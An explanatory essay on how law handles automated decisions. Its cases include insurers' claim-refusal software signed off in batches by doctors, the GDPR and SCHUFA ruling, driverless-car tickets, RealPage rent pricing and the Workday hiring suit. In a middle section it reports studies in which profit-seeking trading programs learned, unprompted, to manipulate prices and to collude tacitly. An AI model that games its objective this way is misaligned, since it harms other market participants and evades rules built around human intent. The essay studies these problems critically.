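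A 2014 company presentation helps explain why Cigna wanted the system. Cigna was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. By adding the test to the PxDx list, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. It estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, which involved a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, 17,800 ordinary refusals would have cost almost $3.6 million, more than they would have saved, so it made more sense to pay the claims. Requiring a doctor had protected patients with small claims mainly by making refusals expensive. Signing in batches removed that protection, and no rule obviously forbade it.

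People wrote PxDx's list, so it isn't a learned system, and Cigna (2025) denies in its formal answer to a lawsuit that PxDx is an "algorithm". But any software that can propose refusals faster than doctors can read files creates the same problem. The list may also have been mostly right. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led its development, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse, and nobody has published an error rate.

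Van Terheyden's appeal suggests that more human attention may not be enough. A different Cigna doctor reviewed the refusal and upheld it, saying that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. That reasoning would rule out paying for the first test that finds one. A doctor who didn't work for Cigna then read the medical record, judged the test necessary and got the bill paid, seven months after the test.

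### What Cigna answers, and what the court has decided

Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their complaint takes the figures of 300,000 refusals and 1.2 seconds from ProPublica's article, so it is not a second source for either. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law, but this was a conditional comment, not a finding about Cigna.

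In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that PxDx speeds up payment for claims that match its policies and sends the others to medical directors, who can approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Even on this account, the software has already compared the procedure with the diagnosis under that policy. A doctor who sees little else can repeat the comparison but has little basis for a different answer, even with five minutes to review the claim. Information that might change the answer, such as a patient's bone pain, is in the medical record.

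The plaintiffs' health plans promised that a medical director would judge medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because it was doctors who used PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plan's plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This is the clearest judicial statement so far that signing off on a decision is not the same as making it. However, the judge was ruling on whether the case could continue, so he had to assume that the plaintiffs' account of PxDx was true.

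Cigna won on other points. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the care. He also found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after. These three could not tell for themselves whether PxDx had reviewed their claims, and they had no evidence to rebut Cigna's sworn evidence that PxDx refusals produce a separate letter and that they had received none.

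The case is still undecided. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties asked the court to let the plaintiffs file their motion to represent a wider class of patients on 29 October, with Cigna's opposition due in January 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

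### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went to a nursing facility for rehabilitation. His UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan paid for about 19 days and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a suit against UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth, filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

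The suit concerns nH Predict, naviHealth's tool for predicting how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million others, according to Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, 2026). Unlike PxDx, which proposes a refusal for a doctor to sign, nH Predict produces only a number of days. UnitedHealth has called it "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

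Whether a predicted length of stay is only a guide depends on what happens to staff who depart from it. The health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and Potter writes that staff who missed it risked discipline. Suppose a care coordinator has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in all. If the target applies to the total, she can give ten extra days to one patient who is recovering slowly, but then the other 49 must leave on schedule. If it applies to each patient, she can extend each stay by less than five hours. In both cases, a doctor who later approves the end of coverage is approving a date largely set by the software.

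The most quoted figure in the dispute, a 90% error rate, is the plaintiffs' claim. They allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their refusals and that roughly 90% of the appealed refusals were reversed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would know whether the other 99,800 refusals were correct, so the true error rate could be close to zero or very high. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 90% is probably too high for the whole group. Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans, which Potter also cites, rest on much more data. In 2023 the plans refused 3.2 million requests for approval of care. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and the plans reversed more than 80% of those. That makes over 300,000 reversals and about 2.8 million refusals that were not appealed.

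In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This is better evidence than the 90% figure because it doesn't depend on who appealed. But it doesn't show that the additional refusals were wrong. It also doesn't show that nH Predict caused them, because naviHealth was taking over more of this work in the same years and made changes beyond the software.

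Like the Cigna case, this one depends on what the insurer promised. The court dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept the contract claims because UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. If the documents had been vaguer, members would have had weaker grounds to sue.

UnitedHealth says the suit starts from a "faulty premise" because the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that dispute for later in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, but ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, its goals, and whether naviHealth designed it to supplant physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool and hand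 over documents on the evaluation and pay of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations.

Georgetown Law's list of filings in the case, which ran to 18 September 2026, included no ruling on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the plaintiffs had until 31 December to ask to represent a wider class, and the case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The court moved at least one earlier deadline in September, so these dates may slip. According to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs want to measure part of the loss as the extra premium members paid for a service they didn't receive. This might spare them from arguing about every patient's medical record. Five of the eight plaintiffs named in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First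 Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) are now estates. In its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025), Humana contests a separate suit that accuses it of using the same tool in place of doctors.

### A signature or an examination?

Regulators and legislatures have responded mainly by describing what the human must consider. Rules from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, took effect in 2024 and require Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's medical history, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In a February 2024 memo, CMS explained that a plan may use software to predict a patient's length of stay, but that someone must reassess the patient's condition before the plan can end coverage.

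California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds similar requirements to the state's older rule about who decides. It bars software from refusing, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Other states have since adopted rules that vary considerably in strength.

| Rule | What it requires | Would a quick signature comply? |
|---|---|---|
| California's older rule | A licensed, competent professional makes the refusal | Arguably, because the text doesn't list what to read |
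| Medicare Advantage rules | The decision rests on the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes | No |
| California SB 1120 | The professional reviews and considers the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | No |
| Arizona, 2025 law | A medical director reviews each refusal individually and uses independent medical judgment | No |
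| Texas, 2025 law | No automated system makes a refusal "wholly or partly" | Unclear, if software picks the cases and the doctor agrees |
| Nebraska, 2025 law | AI is not the sole basis for a refusal | Possibly |

The Medicare, California and Arizona rules therefore require an examination, which is an improvement. But none of the laws in the table specifies what record would prove that the examination took place. California and Texas let regulators inspect the software, which can show what it recommends but not whether a doctor opened the file. An insurer could appear to comply with SB 1120 by adding a sentence to each letter stating that the medical director considered the patient's history.

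Better evidence often already exists. ProPublica's figures came from Cigna's own spreadsheets, in which the company tracked how many PxDx cases each doctor handled every month. A regulator could request such a spreadsheet and quickly calculate the average time per case. A very low average is strong evidence of nominal review, but a high one proves less, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it.

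State laws also miss many patients. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work. It also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have applied to Lokken's plan even if he had lived in California. CMS proposed further provisions on AI in Medicare Advantage in late 2024 but left them out of the final rule issued in April 2025.

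### Europe's rule on decisions "based solely" on software

The European Union has a general rule on this problem that covers lenders as well as insurers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

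Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a nominal human review. If a bank's software refuses a woman's loan and an employee just clicks "confirm", the bank can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply and that she has no right to have a person look at her case. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in their current form in 2018. They wrote that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A 2025 British statute similarly treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it.

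The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) dealt with a different way to avoid the article, in which each of two firms can hold the other responsible. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The lender couldn't have explained the score, which it had bought from SCHUFA.

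The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023, ruling that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. The EU court therefore considered what determined the outcome rather than whose name was on the letter, as the California judge did with the button. Scores are still allowed under the exceptions for contracts, laws and consent, but the applicant has rights against the firm that holds the information. The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case later built on this ruling.

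The judges did not define "strongly". If a bank's loan officers refuse 97 of every 100 applicants whose score is below the cut-off, that rate alone doesn't show whether they copied the score or read all 100 files and agreed with it 97 times. To find out, someone would have to check whether the officers notice wrong scores, for example by planting test cases.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would state when firms may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would settle an argument in favour of lenders, who could employ loan officers to make the decisions. People would keep the right to ask for human intervention. The European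 Parliament and the member states had to agree to the proposal before it could become law.

### Human intervention on request

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, avoids the problem with "solely". Applicants have a right to human intervention whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, so an employee's click doesn't remove that right. A refused applicant can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part. She can give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. When a lender refuses her, it must tell her that the assessment was automated and that she has these rights.

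Letting the applicant speak may be more valuable than the review itself. If the reviewer has only the information the model had, he will probably agree with it, as a PxDx reviewer would. But if the applicant can tell him that the unpaid debt in her file belongs to someone else, he has a fact the model lacked and a reason to check it.

Review on request also makes better use of the reviewer's time. If a lender refuses 10,000 people and 5% of them ask for a review, spending half an hour on each request takes 250 hours. Spread over all 10,000 refusals, the same 250 hours would allow only 90 seconds each. The weakness is that people have to ask, and those who do may not be the ones the software got wrong. The American appeal rates in this area (0.2%, 5% and 12%) come from different groups and sources, but all of them leave the great majority of refusals unreviewed.

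The directive doesn't set a minimum time for the review or specify what the reviewer must read, and it is too recent for there to be any evidence on how lenders carry it out. If lenders reverse almost none of the decisions they review, their models could be very good, or their reviewers could be confirming decisions without checking them.

### Does a human in the process make bad software acceptable?

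Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules that require human involvement can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may overrule it, and some demand that human involvement be meaningful. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who has the final say.

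Green's evidence includes research on automation bias, which the trials with wrong medical advice also illustrate, and studies of people who overrule software badly. In experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, lay participants predicted whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Even with an algorithm's advice, they predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't judge the accuracy of its predictions or their own. Another study he cites found that Kentucky judges were more likely to overrule a lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black. A requirement for human discretion can therefore fail either because people accept bad advice or because they reject good advice. The participants in Green's experiments weren't judges, however, and had only a short description of each defendant.

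The UnitedHealth case gives some support to his point about legitimacy, although he was writing about governments. The company's main defence is that physicians decide and nH Predict only guides them. The Minnesota court ruled that the company doesn't have to hand over the tool's data, rules and source code, because they aren't relevant to the contract claims, which depend on whether physicians decided. The plaintiffs may therefore learn much more about who made the decisions than about whether the predictions were any good. If a jury finds that doctors actually decided, a bad prediction tool could remain in use.

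The best reply to Green comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare workers who answer calls about possible abuse see a risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the fault, but they had two advantages that a PxDx reviewer lacked. They had heard what the caller said, which the score did not include, and they could look at the family's records themselves.

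The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Green doesn't propose removing people from the process. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the system. Allegheny County could have offered some such evidence. An insurer whose doctors sign thousands of refusals a day would find it much harder to produce, and most of the rules above don't require anyone to ask for it.

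## What happens to rules that look for a person's intent, agreement or fault?

Green's demand for proof that oversight works makes sense only where a law requires oversight. Other laws require no review but apply only if a person did or thought something specific, such as driving, making a decision, agreeing with a competitor or intending to deceive. When software does the work, that element may be missing, and the rule then doesn't apply even if the harm is the same. This is usually a scope gap rather than a silent failure, and some of these gaps are obvious.

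### A traffic ticket needs a driver

In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The taxi had no driver, so they contacted the company and wrote no ticket. California law had always tied citations for moving violations to drivers, and police departments took that literally, according to Wheelfront.

Driverless cars can be given parking tickets because those go to the vehicle's owner. Waymo's cars received 589 in San Francisco in 2024. Moving violations are normally charged to the driver, so Texas passed a law in 2017 that treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for the purposes of traffic law.

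California chose a different substitute, a notice to the manufacturer. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation may issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, and may tell the car's remote operator that it is coming, according to the *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The company must then report the incident to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if it is serious. The notices carry no fine, so headlines such as KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* make them sound tougher than they are. But a company can lose its permit for repeated or severe violations.

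The missing fine may not matter much. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and each makes one illegal U-turn a month, or 12,000 a year in total. If police see one in 500, they write 24 notices. At $250 each, fines would cost the company $6,000 a year, less than it would cost to have an engineer investigate. A $250 fine hurts a human driver, who also risks losing her licence. For a company, the closest equivalent is the threat to its permit, and one software correction can fix all 1,000 cars. But somebody at the DMV would first have to recognize that 24 notices from a dozen police departments describe the same fault. There seem to be no public figures yet on how many notices police have issued or what the DMV has done about them, so it is too early to judge whether they work.

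### A decision needs someone to have decided

An Australian who wants to hold a government agency to a decision, or challenge that decision in court, must first show that the agency made one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it.

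Mr Pintarich owed A$821,762.75 in tax and had asked the tax office to waive about $344,000 in interest, according to Accountants Daily. In December 2014 the office sent him a letter offering to accept $839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January. That was only about $17,000 more than the tax itself, so he reasonably thought the office had waived nearly all the interest. He paid on the last day. The office later told him it had not decided about the interest when it sent the letter, and it eventually waived only part of it.

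The officer responsible had typed some information into a template for bulk letters, and the system had produced the rest. He couldn't explain how the crucial words got in and hadn't read the letter before it went out, according to Primerus. The trial judge found no sign of the deliberation or analysis that a decision requires, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. The appeal judges agreed by two to one, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

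There is a case for this result, because Parliament gave officials the power to waive interest so that they could consider each request, and this officer hadn't considered it. Mistakes could also cost the public a lot of money if every mistaken form letter bound the tax office. But the outcome is perverse for the recipient. The letter wasn't binding because the officer was careless. It probably would have been if he had read and approved it, and Mr Pintarich had no way to know whether he had. The Tax Institute (2018) published a commentary complaining that the legal debate over what counts as a decision does little to help run a modern tax system.

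The template was not a learned system, and nobody had meant it to decide anything. The majority's test would cause more trouble if an agency did let software decide such requests, because a refusal or a waiver might not count as a decision without human thought behind it. Justice Kerr argued in dissent that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with automation. In SCHUFA, the EU's judges similarly looked at what determined the outcome.

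Australia's Parliament had already dealt with this in some areas. Under its migration and social security laws, a decision made by an authorised computer program counts as the responsible official's own. The fix is simple but covers only the powers that each statute lists.

### Price fixing needs an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two landlords break this law if they agree over the phone to raise their rents to $2,000, but not if one raises the rent and the other, across the street, notices and does the same.

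RealPage sells software that recommends rents. The US government and several states alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords, which let the landlords keep rents high without contacting one another. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used it to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham, according to WSOC-TV.

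The landlords had signed contracts with RealPage and given it their data and, according to the government, knew their competitors were doing the same. The agreement was therefore between people and companies, and the software carried it out, so the government didn't need to argue that the software had agreed to anything.

RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says that the settlement will end practices that align prices among competing landlords. Its terms, which Multifamily Dive lists, mostly restrict the model's data and design:

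- RealPage may train its models only on nonpublic data that is at least 12 months old, so a discount that a competitor offered last week can't affect what they learn.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing users.
- It must accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government in its case against property managers who used the software.

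These terms are practical because a monitor can check the age of the training data without working out what anybody intended. A federal judge has since approved the settlement, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid the government no damages. One critic told Newsday that the deal is full of loopholes and that RealPage could keep influencing rents with public data alone.

In private lawsuits, a court approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million to renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Some states are still suing, and they dispute RealPage's argument that the federal deal resolves their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Because the federal case against RealPage ended in a settlement, the court did not rule on whether landlords who follow the same software have made an agreement with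 each other.

The government's theory would be much weaker if each landlord had its own program and trained it only on public listings, because the landlords would have no common supplier and would exchange no confidential information. If rents still rose together, a prosecutor would have to prove an agreement some other way, and there might be no agreement to prove.

### Manipulation usually needs an intention

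Much US law on market manipulation depends on what a trader meant to do. Spoofing, for example, is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it, usually to give a false impression of demand. An honest trader may place and cancel the same order because she changed her mind. In the first criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015, prosecutors showed the trader Michael Coscia's intent partly through testimony from the programmer who wrote his software to his instructions.

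If a program learns by trial and error that placing and cancelling orders is profitable, there may be no such instructions. Takanobu Mizuta, a Japanese researcher, demonstrated this in a simulated market in 2020. He gave his program only the goal of making money, and it found a manipulative strategy that nobody had programmed into it.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied a less obvious harm. Their simulated market has a few informed traders who know what an asset is worth, and others who trade at random or pay little attention to such information. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. The informed traders are programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each order size in each situation, where the situation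 includes the recent price. It updates the table after every trade. At first it mostly tries orders at random, but it experiments less over time. The programs can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate. The researchers let them trade until their behaviour settles, then compare their profits with the theoretical profits of competitors and of a cartel.

A simplified example shows why holding back can be profitable. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price for both by $1.

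| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $108.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $106.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Only B holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

The two traders each earn more if both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. Holding back also harms other people, because whoever sells to the traders gets $106 instead of $108 for a share worth $112, and everyone else learns less from the market price about what the share is worth.

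The programs learned to earn more than they would have by competing, and they did so in two different ways. When there was little random trading and enough investors ignored information about the asset's value, the programs limited their trading while prices looked normal, and punished each other by trading aggressively after a price suggested that another program had bought too much. In the example, A gains $2,250 by cheating once but loses $2,000 in every later round in which B makes it compete, so A ends up worse off after two such rounds. This works only if random trading is limited, because otherwise a high price is poor evidence of cheating.

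The other route, called over-pruning, involves no punishment. A program places a large order, random trades happen to move the price against it, and it then rates large orders as a bad choice. If it stops experimenting, it never gets the results that would show the loss was due to chance. When all the programs make this error, they all trade less aggressively and all profit from it. The result is similar to price fixing, but it comes from faulty learning and doesn't require the trust or threats that people need to fix prices.

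Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can't be collusion without a secret agreement, because that is what the word means. This is a fair point about the word, but lawyers have the same difficulty with the conduct, because section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply without an agreement, whatever happens to prices. The simulations are also less relevant to manipulation law than they might seem. Deliberately buying 3,000 shares instead of 4,000 deceives nobody, so it probably isn't manipulation, however bad the buyer's intentions. Mizuta's experiment is closer to what that law forbids.

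No simulation can show how often this happens in real markets. Dou and colleagues' programs are similar to one another and have a very long time to learn in a market whose basic rules never change. Real trading firms use different methods, competitors come and go, and few firms would let a program learn by placing random orders with real money. The effect would also be hard to recognise in actual trading data, because outside a simulation nobody knows how much traders would have earned under competition.

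The best real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues used patterns of price changes to infer which stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed only with each other, their margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted it. The increase took about a year to appear, which fits the idea that the programs had to learn. But the inferences about adoption could be wrong, and selling petrol is much simpler than trading shares.

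### Can courts stretch the old words?

Some of these gaps might close without new laws if judges read old terms more broadly. The most prominent US test concerns hiring. Federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the companies.

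In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it only supplies software and that the discrimination laws don't cover it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional function of rejecting applicants, and Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes between giving that job to a person and to a program. She saw "no need to wait for a legislative fix", because Congress had already made the laws cover agents. But if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, she said, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

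Concerned that no one would be responsible, the judge asked Workday to imagine a vendor that knowingly sold employers a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers knowing that it did so. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so unless the vendor counted as an agent, apparently no one would be liable for intentional discrimination.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) defends the ruling against the objection that an agent must be under the control of whoever it acts for, while an employer can't inspect Workday's model. Chang replies, fairly convincingly, that the right to control an agent is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it, and that an employer can switch off the features, overrule a result or end the contract. Chang also sees strong evidence for the theory in its appearance in a judge's reasoning, a California regulation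 and Mobley's own complaint, all the work of "independent drafters". That is much less convincing, since the plaintiffs' lawyers had good reason to adopt the judge's reasoning. The regulation, from October 2025, matters more because it explicitly includes automated decisions in its definition of an agent, so employers and vendors in California no longer depend on one judge's reading of a federal statute.

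The theory is hardest to apply where software recommends and a recruiter decides. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never overrule its software, but someone would have to find out how often recruiters do so, possibly at hundreds of employers. According to HR Dive, Workday says its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes", much as UnitedHealth says its physicians decide.

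Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminates. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 she ruled that the federal age law protects job applicants from disparate impact, although two federal appeals courts have held that it doesn't. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling early. She also ruled in June that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs under attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday publicly cites its "rigorous" testing, and that claim may well be true, but the plaintiffs can't check it without the data.

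On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If that is right, a rejection in the middle of the night is weaker evidence of AI scoring than it seems, since a simple rule about a required licence could also produce one. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

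Even if Mobley wins, the case shows only some of what courts can do. It got this far because Congress used a broad word, "agent", which Judge Lin read to include a new kind of actor, and because disparate impact claims don't require proof of intent. In the same 2024 order, she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley hadn't alleged facts to support a motive. He argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but under the case law that wasn't enough to show that it intended them.

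The missing driver looks like the same kind of problem as the missing employer, but new legislation was the better answer here and wasn't hard to write. Although a judge could perhaps have called Waymo the driver, courts tend to give a narrow reading to laws that punish people, and no case reaches a judge if officers write no tickets.

Justice Kerr's dissent shows that the Australian judges could have closed the gap themselves. The majority chose not to, so a taxpayer in Mr Pintarich's position now needs a court to rule differently or Parliament to extend to tax law the provisions it already uses for migration and social security.

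Price-fixing law needs little change to cover competitors that share a software supplier and their confidential data, because a court can examine their contracts. It doesn't cover separate programs that learn, without any agreement, to avoid competing on price. A law against that would be hard to draft, because people may lawfully follow each other's prices, and legislators would have to explain why software may not. California and New York passed laws on rent-setting software in October 2025, but these deal mainly with shared tools. Limits on data and design, like those in the RealPage settlement, seem more workable than a ban on software learning not to compete.

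Courts can close part of the gap in manipulation law. If a firm sees its program placing and cancelling thousands of orders to move the price and leaves it running, a prosecutor can argue that the firm now intends the result. That argument doesn't cover the period before anyone notices, and it gives the firm a reason not to check what its program is doing, as the new fair lending rule may do for lenders. Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care would remove that reason, but a US court can't apply it to an offence that Congress defined by intent. The EU's market abuse rules already let regulators penalise trading that gives misleading signals about supply, demand or price, without proof that anyone intended to mislead.

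## What do the enforcement cases show, and what can they not show?

A court can reinterpret an old rule only if somebody brings a case, and a regulator can act only on conduct it knows about. The table compares three private lawsuits with seven public actions, six of which are enforcement actions. The seventh is the CFPB's report on its examinations of unnamed lenders.

| Case | Conduct | Action | How it came to light | Legal basis | Admitted or proved? | Learned system? |
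|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid (Federal Trade Commission) | 2012–2020 | December 2023 | Reuters investigation | Federal ban on unfair practices; an earlier order | No | Yes |
| Pieces Technologies (Texas) | By 2024 | September 2024 | State investigation, trigger unclear | State consumer law | No, denied | Yes |
| Two Sigma (SEC) | 2019–2023 | January 2025 | Staff knew by 2019; how the SEC learned is unclear | Investment advisers' duties | No | Unclear; the fault was staff access |
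| Card and auto lenders (CFPB) | By 2025 | January 2025 | Routine examinations | Federal credit law | Examiners' findings only | Some |
| Earnest (Massachusetts) | 2014–2023 | July 2025 | State investigation, trigger unclear | State consumer law and federal credit law | No, denied | Not the scorecard with the school default rate |
| RealPage (Justice Department) | By 2024 | November 2025 | ProPublica investigation | Antitrust law | No | Yes |
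| Credit Acceptance (40 states and DC) | By 2023 | September 2026 | Unclear | State consumer law | No, denied | A statistical scorecard |
| *Private:* Cigna | 2021–2022 | Filed July 2023 | ProPublica investigation | Mainly health plan terms | Undecided | No |
| *Private:* UnitedHealth | 2022 onwards | Filed November 2023 | Patients and press reports | Health plan terms | Undecided | Apparently |
| *Private:* Workday | By 2023 | Filed 2023 | A rejected applicant | Job discrimination law | Undecided | Disputed for many applicants |

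No authority has proved its allegations at trial in any of these cases, so most of the known facts are one side's account. Only the CFPB's findings clearly came from routine supervision. The cases also provide less evidence about machine learning than a reader of the headlines would expect, because several concern scorecards, lists or staff who could edit a model.

### Earnest's eight-year delay

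Earnest stopped using the school default rate on 13 September 2017, and Massachusetts made its allegations public when it announced the settlement on 10 July 2025, almost eight years later. Suppose the variable raised a borrower's interest rate in June 2017. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep application records for 25 months, so Earnest could have deleted hers in July 2019. A private suit under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act must normally be filed within five years, so her time to sue would have run out in June 2022.

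The settlement gives no start date for the investigation. If the state began investigating in 2023, the variable had gone undetected for about six years. If it began in 2018, it detected the variable quickly but investigated slowly. More audits would help with slow detection and more investigators with slow investigations, but outsiders can't tell which problem Massachusetts had.

Some of the other alleged conduct was more recent, such as the immigration rule that ended in June 2023. But the ban on using the school default rate changed nothing for new applicants, because Earnest had already stopped using the rate. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office now requires the company to keep records of each decision for four years. Under that rule, Earnest could have deleted the last records involving the rate in September 2021, long before the settlement. The requirement that staff have a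 way to report concerns about algorithmic bias without repercussions may be more useful, because employees can notice a problem years before an applicant does.

### Rite Aid's face recognition alerts

From 2012 to 2020, the drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, described the system in a court complaint (FTC (2023)).

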